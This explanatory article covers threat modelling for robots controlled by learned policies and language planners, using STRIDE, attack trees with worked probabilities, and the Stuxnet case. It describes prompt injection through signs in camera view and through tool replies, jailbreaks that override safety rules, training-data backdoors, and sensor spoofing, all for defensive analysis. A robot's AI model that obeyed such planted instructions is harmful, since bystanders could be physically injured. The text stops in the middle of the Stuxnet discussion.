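# Threat modelling for robots run by learned policies: model, software and hardware

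## What a robot run by a learned policy is made of, and who might attack it

A robot run by a learned policy takes its movements from a trained model instead of from rules written by an engineer. The model turns sensor readings and instructions into actions, such as closing the gripper, stepping left or putting a cup down. Threat modelling means asking, ideally before the robot ships, who could make it do something else, through which part, and with what result. Attacks on office computers usually lead to lost data or money, but an attack on a robot can also injure people nearby.

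*What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes four stages in the history of robots. In the 1980s and 1990s, industrial arms repeated fixed trajectories and mobile robots followed lines on the floor. Machine learning then entered one subsystem at a time, for example to recognise objects. From the 2010s, policies began to map sensor inputs straight to actions, and in the 2020s foundation models (large models trained on broad collections of text, images and other data) added language. Each stage widened the range of inputs a robot acts on. A conventional robot takes in structured goals and sensor streams. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a robot built on foundation models may also take in a sign on the wall, a web page, its own stored history or a message from another robot. An attacker who controls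 one of these inputs may not need access to the motor controllers.

### From instruction to motion

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a robot run by two models, using the example of packing a suitcase for a trip to London. The first, a language planner, is a language model that turns an instruction into steps for other software to carry out. With the user's permission, it looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast, picks suitable clothes, and issues steps such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The second, a vision-language-action model (VLA), is a learned policy that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. It splits each step into segments of a few seconds, such as taking the jacket from the wardrobe, and splits those into gripper motions. Meanwhile, the planner checks whether each step has succeeded and decides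 when to start the next.

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", the security field's name for a structured survey), write the same path as a chain of functions. Let $u$ be the instruction, $s_t$ the state of the surroundings at time $t$, and $x_t$ the state of the robot's own body. Then

$$o_t=\mathcal{P}(s_t),\qquad p_t=\mathcal{G}(u,o_{\le t}),\qquad a_t=\Pi(o_{\le t},p_t),$$

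$$c_t=\mathcal{K}(a_t,x_t),\qquad x_{t+1}=\mathcal{E}(x_t,c_t).$$

Perception $\mathcal{P}$ turns the scene into observations $o_t$. Planning $\mathcal{G}$ turns the instruction and the observations so far into a plan $p_t$, and the policy $\Pi$ turns the plan and the observations into an action $a_t$. Motion control $\mathcal{K}$ converts the action into commands $c_t$ that the joints can physically follow, and the motors $\mathcal{E}$ execute them. The robot's movement changes the camera's view, and the loop starts again.

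Each function uses the previous one's output without checking it, so a false value that enters early carries through to all the later functions. A person or a program can check the plan $p_t$ for such errors before the robot moves, but only in some designs. A language planner covers only $\mathcal{G}$, while a VLA covers both $\mathcal{G}$ and $\Pi$ and may never produce a readable plan.

The learned part can extend further down, to the actuators. *Introducing Helix 02*, from the humanoid robot maker Figure, describes three stacked networks. The top one interprets language and the scene, the middle one sets targets for every joint 200 times a second, and the lowest sends commands to the actuators 1,000 times a second, replacing 109,504 lines of hand-written code. In the earlier version, described in Figure's *Helix*, the language model ran at 7 to 9 cycles a second. At that rate, Helix 02's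 lowest network would send more than a hundred commands between one reading of the scene and the next, and a filter on the robot's instructions would check none of them.

Middleware, most often ROS 2 (the second version of the Robot Operating System), carries messages between the programs along this path. One program publishes camera frames or speed commands on a named channel, and others subscribe to it. An attacker can use such a channel to bypass the learned policy. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an intruder's program that joins the channel without an identity check and publishes a false speed. The motors then exceed their safe range even though the policy has worked correctly.

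A well-built robot also has a safety controller outside the path, a separate device that stops or limits the robot when it leaves set bounds. The protection depends mostly on that separation. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's newer language planner halts a humanoid when a person comes near and resumes work once the area is clear. This is useful, but because the halt comes from the planner, an input that misleads the planner or an intruder who suppresses its messages can also prevent the halt. A safety controller with its own sensor and connection to the motors' power would still act.

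### Three layers

The path can be divided into three layers. The model layer contains the learned policy, the language planner and the data used to train them. The software layer contains everything that runs and connects the machine: firmware (code stored on a device to start and operate its hardware), the operating system, middleware, apps, network links and cloud accounts. The hardware layer contains sensors, computing boards, motors, safety circuits and debug ports (connectors engineers use to inspect and reprogram a board).

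A teardown of one humanoid shows how much of the machine is software. In *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) took apart a Unitree G1, a Chinese-made model with 43 movable joints, for the security company Alias Robotics. The system consisted of cloud services, a phone app, and the robot itself, which had two onboard computers. The app connected to the robot over Bluetooth and the kind of link browsers use for video calls. On the robot, one supervising program launched 22 services, including a motion controller, a speech interface, an updater and a bridge to ROS 2. The installed version of ROS 2 had been out of support since May 2023. The robot also stayed permanently connected to outside servers and sent them its state and sensor data.

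The phone app and the cloud account are outside the robot, but they belong to the software layer because both can send the robot commands or new code. Every link between these parts is a trust boundary, a point where data passes from a less trusted part to a more trusted one. Examples include the app's connection to the robot and the camera's view of a room that strangers can enter.

Recent surveys divide the stack differently, and one attack is enough to show it. Suppose someone slips bad examples into a robot's training data:

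| Survey | Layers | Where poisoned training data belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Physical interaction; system and middleware; algorithm and decision; cloud-edge and data | Cloud-edge and data |
| Liu and colleagues | Development and supply chain; external information input; cognition and decision; infrastructure and collaboration; physical execution and availability | Development and supply chain |
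| Gong and colleagues | Foundation model; embodied system; supporting ecosystem; governance impact | Foundation model |

*SoK*, a survey of humanoid security (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), presents a fourth scheme with seven layers, running from the physical body up to the social interface. It puts firmware tampering in the physical layer, and poisoned models and malicious remote updates in the decision-making layer. Firmware tampering and malicious updates both replace code on the robot, however, and fall in the software layer as defined above.

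These schemes are all valid, but they divide attacks differently. Liu and colleagues sort an attack by the first trust boundary it crosses, and Gong and colleagues by where the risk mainly enters. Ma and colleagues sort by cause, separating flaws of language models, flaws of machines under computer control, and failures that appear only when the two are combined. Feng and colleagues say explicitly that other divisions are useful too. Because the schemes differ, a count of attacks "per layer" in one survey cannot be compared with a count in another, which makes it harder to establish which layer carries most of the risk.

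### What a threat model asks

A threat model specifies what to protect, who might attack it, what access the attacker has, and what harm to prevent. For a home robot, one threat model might cover the residents' safety against a stranger at an open window, who cannot log in but can speak to the robot and might get it to unlock the door. Another might cover video of the residents against someone who has stolen a cloud password and could use the video for blackmail. These two threat models call for almost entirely different defences, even for the same robot.

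In threat modelling, the things to protect are called assets. Alias Robotics' *Case Studies* list the physical safety of users as an asset, alongside disk space and sensor data, in a threat model of a modular robot arm. Under University of York guidance on collaborative robots, which work next to people, operators must also be able to carry out emergency procedures quickly and safely. An attack that only disables the stop button therefore does harm even before the robot moves.

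The ROS 2 project's threat model first lists every person and outside system that interacts with the robot, to identify whom to defend against. A threat model should also record separately what each attacker can reach and what they know. Liu and colleagues distinguish a black-box attacker, who can only supply inputs and watch the results, from a white-box attacker, who has the model's weights or training data. Many laboratory attacks need white-box knowledge, so a patch computed from a model's weights is weak evidence about what a passer-by could do to a robot whose weights are secret.

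The difference between security and safety is intent. A lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, can report a false obstacle because an attacker fired a laser at the sensor or because of an unlucky reflection. Feng and colleagues use this case to show that the same failure can belong to both fields. A threat model covers the attacker, but the safety controller has to handle the false obstacle whatever its cause.

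Engineers usually record the answers in data-flow diagrams, which show how data moves through the system, and attack trees, which break an attacker's goal into steps.

### Attackers by starting access

A bystander has no account and only the tools that fit in a bag, but can speak to the robot, hold something up to its camera or rearrange the room. Surve and colleagues call humanoids "perimeter-less" because they work in hospitals and public venues, where anyone can walk up to them. A bystander can attack the model layer through the robot's normal sensor inputs, and can also use a laser or loudspeaker to interfere with the sensors themselves.

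Someone within radio range can try to attack the robot over Bluetooth or Wi-Fi. They don't need a login to start, and they usually target the software that pairs the robot with a phone.

An attacker on the same network can reach the services that the robot offers to other computers, including middleware if the robot's owner has not secured it. That network can be the internet. Surve and colleagues cite a scan by DeMarinis and colleagues that found more than 100 robot systems running ROS that were open to anyone online.

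A cloud intruder has a stolen account or has broken into the maker's servers. This attacker can work from anywhere, and one break-in may give access to every robot that the servers manage.

A supplier can attack a robot before it arrives, through a training set, a downloaded model, a software package or a part. Surve and colleagues describe an experiment in which Belikovetsky and colleagues sabotaged a drone by altering one file, the design for its 3D-printed propeller, without needing access to the drone. The propeller passed visual inspection and then broke in flight.

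The last attacker has physical access to the robot, as a thief, repair technician or previous owner would. On the G1, Mayoral-Vilches found that the chest cavity gives direct access to the main board. Physical access is the deepest kind, but it normally compromises one robot at a time, unless the robot holds secrets that it shares with others. Every G1, for example, used the same key for one layer of encryption on its configuration files. The analysis did not break a second layer, which was tied to each robot's hardware.

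An attacker's initial access is a poor guide to how far they can get, because each step in an attack chain provides the access needed for the next. For example, someone who starts within radio range of the robot may end up controlling its motors.

### Five kinds of attack

Prompt injection is text or speech from an untrusted source that a model treats as an instruction. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safety training was meant to prevent. An adversarial object is a physical item or patch designed to make a model misread a scene. Sensor spoofing feeds a sensor a false physical signal, such as a laser pulse that a lidar registers as an obstacle. A backdoor is behaviour hidden in a model or program until a chosen trigger activates it.

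Prompt injection, adversarial objects and backdoor triggers can look alike. A sheet of paper on a wall is a prompt injection if it bears a written order that the robot reads correctly and obeys, and a better camera would make this attack more effective. The sheet is an adversarial object if it bears a pattern that makes the model mistake a person for empty floor. Liu and colleagues stress the difference because a robot needs a rule about who may give it orders to resist the first attack, and more robust perception to resist the second. The sheet could also be the trigger for a backdoor planted through the training data months earlier, in which case taking it down would leave the backdoor in the model.

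Some categories overlap. For example, Ma and colleagues note that a jailbreak may arrive by prompt injection. According to *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), digital defences alone cannot always compensate for a sensor that reacts to interfering sound, light or electromagnetic fields.

### The precedent of plant control

Software moved heavy machinery long before anyone trained a robot on video. Industrial control systems (ICS) are the computers that run physical systems such as power grids, pipelines and factories. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* from NIST, the US standards institute, classes them as operational technology, meaning programmable systems that detect or cause changes in the physical world.

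Three industrial control system (ICS) terms recur in accounts of the best-documented attacks. A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a small, rugged computer that reads sensors and locally switches motors, valves or breakers. A safety instrumented system independently monitors the same process and shuts it down when it passes a dangerous limit. An operator screen shows staff the state of the plant and takes their commands. In a robot, the counterparts are the motor controller, the safety controller, and the phone app or handheld control panel, respectively.

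Industrial plants matter as a precedent mainly because they have a history of real attacks. Surve and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no major, publicly documented cyberattack had yet targeted humanoids. Mayoral-Vilches concludes from this that the field is building elaborate frameworks without incidents to test them, whereas defences elsewhere in computing grew out of real attacks.

Published experiments on industrial equipment show techniques that would carry over to robots run by learned policies. Surve and colleagues describe how Quarta and colleagues installed altered firmware on a factory robot's handheld panel, which accepted code without a valid signature. The panel then showed the operator false information about what the robot was doing. Govil and colleagues hid what was effectively a backdoor in a PLC program, although the system had no learned model. The hidden code stayed inactive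 until a chosen condition arose, then overwrote control values or sensor readings.

Plant incidents are good evidence about a robot's software, its hardware and the value of an independent safety controller, but much weaker evidence about attacks that enter through the model. Nobody can yet read a VLA's weights the way an engineer can, in principle, read a PLC program line by line and find the hidden branch. Unlike the robot, a pump controller also has no microphone or camera, so a stranger cannot redirect it by speaking or holding up a sign.

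## Data-flow diagrams and attack trees

Engineers use data-flow diagrams to find threats to a robot and attack trees to compare them, because knowing who might attack and from where is not enough to tell which attacks matter most.

### Data-flow diagrams and STRIDE

*Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling* (2026) defines the four basic elements of a data-flow diagram. A process is any running code, a data store is a file or database, and an external entity is a person or any code outside the designer's control. Data flows connect the other three. On a robot, the motion controller would be a process, the stored map a data store, and a bystander an external entity. A second version of the notation added trust boundaries.

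STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of threat, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg introduced in 1999. Karachristou and Clark, in *Impact of security on safety*, part of the University of York guidance on collaborative robots, pair each threat with the security property it violates. They also apply the list to a robot arm that welds metal parts:

| Threat | Property it violates | Example on the welding robot |
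|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A device poses as the operator's handheld panel |
| Tampering | Integrity | An intruder alters the robot's reported state |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation (being able to prove who did what) | An intruder deletes the logs |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Someone copies unencrypted logs |
| Denial of service | Availability | An attacker triggers the emergency stop |
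| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | An add-on program runs with unlimited rights |

The emergency stop appears here as a target because anyone who can trigger it at will can halt production. Karachristou and Clark also advise repeating the whole analysis after each fix. For instance, adding a camera that recognises authorised users by their faces gives attackers a new way in.

Only a process is open to all six STRIDE threats. An attacker can tamper with a data flow, read it or block it, for example, but the other three threats don't apply. Checking every element still takes a long time, so many analysts apply STRIDE to interactions instead, concentrating on data flows that cross a trust boundary.

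### Six crossings on one robot

*From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) applies the interaction method to a ground robot. An edge server, a computer near the robot, collects the operator's instructions and a description of the scene and combines them into a prompt, the text given to a language model. The server sends the prompt to a language planner in the cloud, translates the plan it gets back into commands, and transmits them to the robot by radio.

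One trust boundary encloses the server and another encloses the robot. The cloud planner is outside both, because the robot's owner controls neither its weights nor its training data. Data crosses the boundaries at six places:

| Crossing | What passes | Examples of threats |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and server | Tasks in, status reports out | Stolen logins; prompt injection; false reports that hide unsafe behaviour |
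| Server and cloud planner | Prompts out, plans back | A substituted plan; an unsafe plan that the server forwards unchecked |
| External camera and server | Video in | A fake camera; adversarial objects; writing in view that the planner obeys |
| Outside information services and the server or planner | Maps, weather and other facts in | A fake service; an instruction hidden in a reply |
| Server and robot | Commands out, sensor data back | Altered or replayed commands; jamming; altered sensor data |
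| Robot and surroundings | Movements out, observations in | Deceptive signs; sensor spoofing; a device inserted between camera and computer |

Nagaraja and colleagues divide the threats into three kinds. Conventional threats are those familiar from computer security, such as stolen passwords and intercepted messages. Adversarial threats make a perception model misread its input, and conversational threats, such as prompt injection and jailbreaks, work through language. Security researchers keep a separate public catalogue for each kind, but the data flows that cross the robot's trust boundaries do not fall into the same three groups.

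The radio link between the server and the robot is exposed to all three kinds of threat. An intruder on the link can change a command in transit, which is a conventional threat, or disturb the sensor data so that the vision software misclassifies an object, which is an adversarial one. The link also allows prompt injection, because it carries images from the robot's camera, and a written instruction that someone has placed in the room can reach the language planner in those images. Encrypting and authenticating the link would stop the intruder from changing anything, but the link would still deliver the image of the planted instruction, so a network team could secure it and leave the robot vulnerable to prompt injection.

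STRIDE covers one crossing at a time, so Nagaraja and colleagues also trace how attacks move between crossings in three attack chains, each ending in an unsafe movement.

One chain begins with a malicious instruction from the operator, or from someone using the operator's account. The interface checks the instruction's form but cannot detect malicious intent. The server combines the instruction with the scene description and the safety rules. If the instruction overrides those rules, the cloud planner returns an unsafe plan, and the server checks the plan's syntax and dispatches it. No component between the operator and the robot independently checks whether the plan is safe. The only safeguard is the planner's own safety training, which the instruction was written to defeat.

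A second chain starts with writing or an adversarial pattern in view of the external camera. The vision software turns the image into a scene description, which enters the prompt as text. In an older robot, a manipulated image could make the software mistake one object for another, but here it can redirect the whole plan because the model reading the description follows instructions.

In the third chain, the cloud planner consults an outside service while making the plan, and an attacker who controls the service puts an instruction in the reply. The server cannot check the reply because the exchange takes place entirely on the provider's side, and the finished plan arrives with no record of the exchange. Any of the three chains can also outlast the original attack if the server saves the malicious text in its session memory, since later prompts will include it.

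The study analyses a design, and Nagaraja and colleagues leave a test on a physical robot to future work. They support each chain with published attacks on its central step. Their diagram has no separate safety controller, which is partly why every chain ends in unsafe movement. Adding one would leave the three design weaknesses in place but might stop the robot before it hurt anyone.

The crossings also depend on the architecture. Nagaraja and colleagues point out that if the language model runs on the robot itself, attackers cannot intercept prompts and plans on the network.

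### From a list of threats to a tree

A STRIDE analysis produces a long list of threats that is hard to rank. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, found this with their own earlier list for a healthcare assistant built on a language model. An entry such as "indirect prompt injection" leaves out the conditions the attack requires and the harm it would cause, so they used attack trees to add this information. The trees also showed that prompt injection through outside content and poisoning of the assistant's knowledge base share a precondition, unfiltered third-party material, so one defence could address both.

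Bruce Schneier popularised the method. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses the example of a burglar who wants to open a safe. The goal is at the top, and below it are the alternatives: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange for someone to install it badly. An OR node joins these alternatives because any one of them is enough. Eavesdropping on the combination is an AND node because the burglar must both listen in and get the owner to say the combination aloud. The leaves are the steps at the bottom, which the analyst does not break down further.

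The analyst assigns values to the leaves and calculates upwards. If the child nodes have costs $c_1,\dots,c_n$ and probabilities of success $p_1,\dots,p_n$, the rules are:

| Node | Cost to the attacker | Probability, if the steps are independent |
|---|---|---|
| OR | $\min(c_1,\dots,c_n)$ | $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$ |
| AND | $c_1+\dots+c_n$ | $\prod_i p_i$ |

The attacker pays only for the cheapest route at an OR node, but for every step at an AND node. If the attacker tries every route at an OR node, the attack fails only when all of them fail, which has probability $\prod_i(1-p_i)$, so the probability of success is $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$.

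Schneier applied this reasoning to an attack tree for PGP, a program for encrypting email. Users worried about key length, but the tree contained many easier ways to read someone's messages, such as recording what they typed. A longer key added almost no security overall. A robot maker could make the same mistake by hardening a language planner against jailbreaks while leaving the robot's maintenance account open.

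An attack tree also has to match the attacker. Schneier notes that bored graduate students usually won't resort to bribery or blackmail, so an analyst worried only about them can ignore those branches. The same tree for a robot would need different values for a bystander and for an intruder in the robot's cloud systems, because a step that is trivial for one may be impossible for the other.

Schneier's account of attack trees was mathematically informal. In 2005, Mauw and Oostdijk's *Foundations of Attack Trees* defined a tree's meaning as a set of attacks, each a collection of leaves sufficient to reach the goal. Two teams might group the intermediate steps quite differently for the same robot, but their trees are equivalent if they contain the same attacks.

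This definition gives a test for when calculating upwards is legitimate. Write $\vee$ for the operation at OR nodes and $\wedge$ for the one at AND nodes. Both must give the same result whatever the order and grouping of their inputs, and $\wedge$ must distribute over $\vee$:

$$x\wedge(y\vee z)=(x\wedge y)\vee(x\wedge z).$$

The attacker's minimum cost is the same whether it is calculated up the tree or attack by attack, because $x+\min(y,z)=\min(x+y,\,x+z)$. A natural measure of the defender's cost can differ between the two methods. Suppose three attacks use different routes but all need the safety controller to fail. Repairing the controller costs 3, and blocking any one route costs 4. Calculating up the tree gives 3, because one repair stops all three attacks. Adding up the cheapest defence against each attack gives 9, because it counts the same repair three times. A budget based on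 the second method would greatly overstate the cost of a shared defence.

### A worked tree for a robot

Suppose a robot harms someone only if a harmful command reaches its motors and its safety controller then fails to stop the movement. The probabilities and costs here are all invented, and the costs are in arbitrary units:

- **Harm** (AND)
  - **A harmful command** (OR)
    - A: a misleading scene fools the learned policy (probability 0.02, cost 40)
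    - B: someone misleads the language planner (probability 0.1, cost 10)
    - C: an intruder takes over the robot's computer (probability 0.3, cost 5)
  - D: the safety controller fails to stop the movement (probability 0.1, cost 30)

A and B are attacks on the model layer, and C is an attack on the software layer. The probability of a harmful command is

$$1-(0.98\times0.9\times0.7)\approx0.383,$$

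and multiplying by 0.1 for the safety controller gives a probability of harm of about 0.038. The cheapest attack costs $5+30=35$.

The tree is most useful for comparing defences. Each row below makes one change to the original values:

| Change | Probability of harm | Cost of cheapest attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.038 | 35 |
| Halve the probability of B | 0.035 (down 9%) | 35 |
| Halve the probability of C | 0.025 (down 35%) | 35 |
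| Halve the probability of D | 0.019 (down 50%) | 35 |
| Raise the cost of B to 100 | 0.038 | 35 |
| Raise the cost of C to 50 | 0.038 | 40 |

Halving D has the largest effect because every attack in the tree must get past the safety controller. A better planner helps much less, since most harmful commands come from elsewhere. Even if the maker eliminated A and B, the takeover route alone would leave a probability of 0.03.

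An analyst can use the costs to estimate how an attacker might respond to a defence. Making B ten times as expensive changes nothing for an attacker who was going to use C. Raising the cost of C tenfold, from 5 to 50, adds only 5 to the total, because misleading the planner then becomes the cheapest route. An attacker willing to spend 38 would give up, but one willing to spend 45 would switch to the planner. Once the takeover route is closed, a defence at the model that was worth little before is worth much more.

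*Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) formally distinguishes the probability of harm from the probability of the most likely single attack. In the invented tree, the most likely attack combines a takeover with a failed safety controller and has a probability of $0.3\times0.1=0.03$, while the total probability of harm is 0.038 because it includes the other routes. Nagaraja and Bahsi score each risk by its most plausible path. This is quick, and close enough here, but it would understate the danger to a robot with dozens of moderately likely weaknesses.

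### When an attack also disables the defence

The analysis so far assumes that the safety controller fails independently of everything else. *Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, 2012) adds defences to the diagram as nodes that an attacker can attack in turn. In its example, a data centre hires a guard to watch the locked doors. The guard needs keys to every room, so intruders can now bribe or overpower the guard or steal the keys, and the centre installs cameras in response. Drawing a safety controller this way leads the analyst to ask who can reprogram it or switch it off. Attackers have already targeted such devices, for example with the Triton malware in an industrial plant.

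Suppose the robot's main computer can change the safety controller's settings, so that an intruder who takes over the computer can disable the controller as well. C is now enough to cause harm without D. The probability that A or B succeeds is $1-0.98\times0.9=0.118$, which gives

$$P(\text{harm})=0.3+0.7\times0.118\times0.1\approx0.31.$$

The probability of harm is eight times what it was, and the cheapest attack costs 5 instead of 35. The original four probabilities are unchanged, but the value of the defences has changed. Making the controller twice as reliable now cuts the probability of harm by about 1%, while halving the probability of a takeover cuts it by 48%.

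Partial independence helps less than one might hope. If an intruder who controls the main computer defeats the safety controller only half the time, the probability of harm is still about 0.16, four times the original figure. The risk depends on whether the main computer can reach the controller, even if the design documents show the controller as a separate box.

This change also breaks the simple method of calculating upwards from the leaves. C would now appear under two nodes, once as a source of harmful commands and once as a way to defeat the controller, so the diagram would no longer strictly be a tree. Applying the rules mechanically would count the cost of one takeover twice, giving 10 when the true cost is 5. The probability would come out at 0.14, less than half the correct figure, because the rule treats a single event as two independent ones.

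Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues demonstrate the problem with three attack steps that cost 3, 2 and 4. The attacker must satisfy two conditions, and the step that costs 2 satisfies both, but the usual rules count it twice and return 4 instead of 2. They also prove that finding the smallest successful attack in a diagram with shared steps is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large diagram. Their own method converts the diagram into a compact chart of yes-or-no decisions. It works well in practice, though the chart can become enormous in the worst case.

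Some measures are still calculated correctly when branches of the tree share a step. The minimum skill an attacker needs is one such measure, because its AND rule takes the skill required by the most demanding step, and counting that step twice does not change the result. For a tree as small as the robot's, an analyst can list the successful attacks by hand. Large trees need software that detects repeated steps, which a spreadsheet that applies only the four basic rules does not do.

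### Limits of the numbers

Most values given to the leaves of an attack tree are judgements. Nagaraja and Bahsi rate likelihood from 1 to 5, based on how technically difficult an attack is and how much the attacker must know about the system's workings. Such a scale can separate an easy attack from a very hard one, but the product of several ratings is still a judgement rather than a measurement.

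Some results depend less on these guesses than others. If B and C exchanged probabilities in the original tree, the total would stay the same, but halving B would cut it by 35% and halving C by only 9%. The ranking of the planner against the robot's computer therefore depends entirely on two invented numbers. Halving D would halve the probability of harm whatever the values, as long as every attack has to get past an independent controller. An engineer can check that condition on the machine without estimating any probability.

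The number of attack paths does not show how probable they are. Parts (2024), in *Attack Pattern Assessment of Telepresence Robots in Healthcare Systems Context*, built an attack tree for wheeled robots that let doctors and relatives visit patients by video. A program combined entries from public catalogues of weaknesses with the robots' components, and three language models were then used to classify each path as realistic or unrealistic. All three classified 312 of the 1,580 paths as realistic, and 57% of those belonged to the software domain.

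That percentage depends on the catalogues at least as much as on the robots. Parts initially gave every path the same likelihood and did not model how often real attackers would use it. State attackers account for 25% of the paths, although it cites an industry report that attributes 7% of attacks to state-affiliated groups. An attacker may be able to follow many paths but have no interest in attacking a hospital robot.

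Evidence of past attacks can at least separate plausible guesses from speculative ones. *The EMB3D™ Threat Model for Embedded Devices* (Hahn, Cyprus and colleagues, 2024), written for MITRE, a US research organisation, catalogues threats to the small computers inside machines. It grades each threat by whether attackers have used it on such a device, whether it relies on a weakness that someone has exploited, whether researchers have demonstrated it, or whether it remains theoretical. These grades are not probabilities, and they change as researchers and attackers learn more. An analyst could still use them to avoid giving a laboratory demonstration and a common criminal technique the same value by default.

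Dependence between steps is harder to estimate than the probability of any single leaf. Kordy, Pouly and Schweitzer, in *A Probabilistic Framework for Security Scenarios with Dependent Actions*, call the usual assumption of independence unrealistic. In their example, a computer has an antivirus program installed with probability 0.6. The program runs with probability 0.9 if installed and never otherwise, so the probability that it is installed and running is 0.54. Treating "installed" and "running" as independent and multiplying their overall probabilities, 0.6 and 0.54, would give 0.32.

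Their remedy is to combine the tree with a Bayesian network, a diagram that records how the probability of one event depends on others. This handles dependence correctly, but it requires more probabilities, and the researchers chose theirs by intuition. For a robot, the analyst would need to know how often the safety controller fails given that an intruder already controls the main computer. Records of ordinary breakdowns would not show this, because an intruder can time an attack for when the controller is weakest.

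Attackers also learn and try again. A probability of 0.1 for D might mean that the controller fails to stop one harmful movement in ten. If these failures are independent, an intruder who stays in the robot's computer and can send ten such commands has a probability of $1-0.9^{10}\approx0.65$ of getting at least one past the controller. If the failure is systematic, such as a blind spot in the controller's sensor, the intruder needs to find it only once. A leaf value therefore means little unless the analyst states whether it covers one attempt, one intrusion or a year of operation. Schneier also separates the chance that someone will try an attack from the chance that it will succeed, and both change over time.

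The most serious error in an attack tree may be a missing branch. Leaving out an alternative under an OR node is equivalent to giving it zero probability and infinite cost. Adding it can only raise the calculated probability of harm, and either lowers the minimum attack cost or leaves it unchanged. A tree with missing branches therefore makes a robot look safer than it is, even when every value in the tree is correct.

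The attack tree in Parts, for example, contains no paths from the communications domain, although the robots' purpose is to carry video calls over a network. The filtering removed all of them because the catalogues contained too few links between those attacks and the robots' components.

Schneier advises giving the tree to someone else, letting them add what they think of, and repeating this over several months if necessary. Automation can speed up the first draft. *ThreatForest* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to build attack trees from the source code of cloud software, producing an average of 12 threats and 240 attack steps for each application. A panel of language models rated the quality of the threats, trees and proposed defences between 0.63 and 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. Leo and colleagues still require experts to review the results before anyone relies on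 them, and the system prompts reviewers to identify missing threats. Source code would be an incomplete starting point for a robot because it does not record who can enter the room the robot is in.

The scope of an analysis can also exclude branches from an attack tree. Nagaraja and colleagues leave out poisoned training data and tampering with the model's supply chain because they assume that the owner rents the planner from an outside provider. A tree based only on their six crossings would omit a backdoor planted in the model before the robot was switched on.

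## Stuxnet and Triton: attacks built to change a physical process

The worked attack tree assumed that an intruder could get from a machine's main computer to the device meant to stop it. Attackers have built software that does this in at least two industrial plants. Stuxnet, which researchers found in 2010, targeted uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Triton, which came to light in 2017, targeted the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Neither plant ran on a learned policy, but both attacks show how a software intrusion can threaten heavy machinery while operators see nothing wrong.

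### How Stuxnet reached an isolated plant

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium gas in a rotor. The model at Natanz spun at about 63,000 revolutions a minute, and the plant connected its centrifuges in groups of 164, called cascades. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) divides the Stuxnet attack into three stages: ordinary computers spread the malicious code, industrial controllers carried out its commands, and a physical weakness turned those commands into damage. The weakness at Natanz was the rotor, which can break under excess pressure or at the wrong speed.

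The plant's control systems had no internet connection, so someone had to carry the code in. Engineers program a PLC from a Windows computer, often a laptop, which they connect to the controller and later take away. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* reconstructs a likely route, labelled as speculation, in which a contractor or insider, perhaps unknowingly, brought in an infected removable drive and the code spread between computers until it reached one used to program controllers.

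Langner is more confident that contractors carried Stuxnet into the plant. The plant was well guarded, but attackers could infect the laptops of less careful companies that already had permission to enter. Each copy of Stuxnet kept a record of the computers it had passed through, and Symantec used these records to trace about 12,000 infections to five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. This is consistent with an indirect route but doesn't prove who brought Stuxnet into the plant.

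The code also spread far beyond its target. Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers by late September 2010, roughly 60% of them in Iran. Very few were at risk of sabotage, because the code first checked for a particular arrangement of industrial equipment and did not tamper with other controllers.

### False commands and false readings

Stuxnet contained two attacks on the rotors. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, describes the older one, which was in circulation by November 2007. Iran's centrifuges broke often, so the plant had a protection system that closed valves around any machine that began to vibrate, isolating it while the rest kept running. The malicious code used this system to close the valves on most centrifuges in up to six cascades. Gas could still enter the remaining centrifuges but could not leave, so the pressure rose.

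Relief valves should then have opened. Langner believes the code changed the calibration of the pressure sensors so that the valve controllers registered any pressure as normal, but he treats this detail as an assumption.

Before closing the valves, the code recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, which it then replayed in a loop so that the operator screens showed a healthy plant. The plant's own control program received the same recording and kept calculating responses to it, but the malicious code blocked those responses from reaching the valves.

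The newer attack, launched in 2009, changed the rotors' speed. According to Symantec, the code monitored normal operation for about 13 days and then raised the speed setting by about a third for 15 minutes. About 27 days later, it commanded the motors to slow almost to a stop and then speed back up, which took 50 minutes. Rotors vibrate as they pass through certain speeds, and they can break each time.

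Stuxnet replayed recorded readings only during the valve attack. Many accounts say it did so during the speed attack too, but Langner, whose own team had publicised the recording in 2010, corrects them. The speed attack suspended the plant's control program, so the speed values in the controller's memory stopped updating. Any screen that displayed them would have shown the last normal figure. This crude method could work because a centrifuge's speed is supposed to stay constant, whereas a frozen pressure reading might have looked odd.

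Stuxnet also deceived engineers who inspected the controllers. It replaced the software component that their programming tool used to read a controller's code, and the substitute left out the malicious parts. Langner thinks staff in the hall without ear protection could still have heard the speed attack, because 164 rotors slowing down and starting again would noticeably change the sound.

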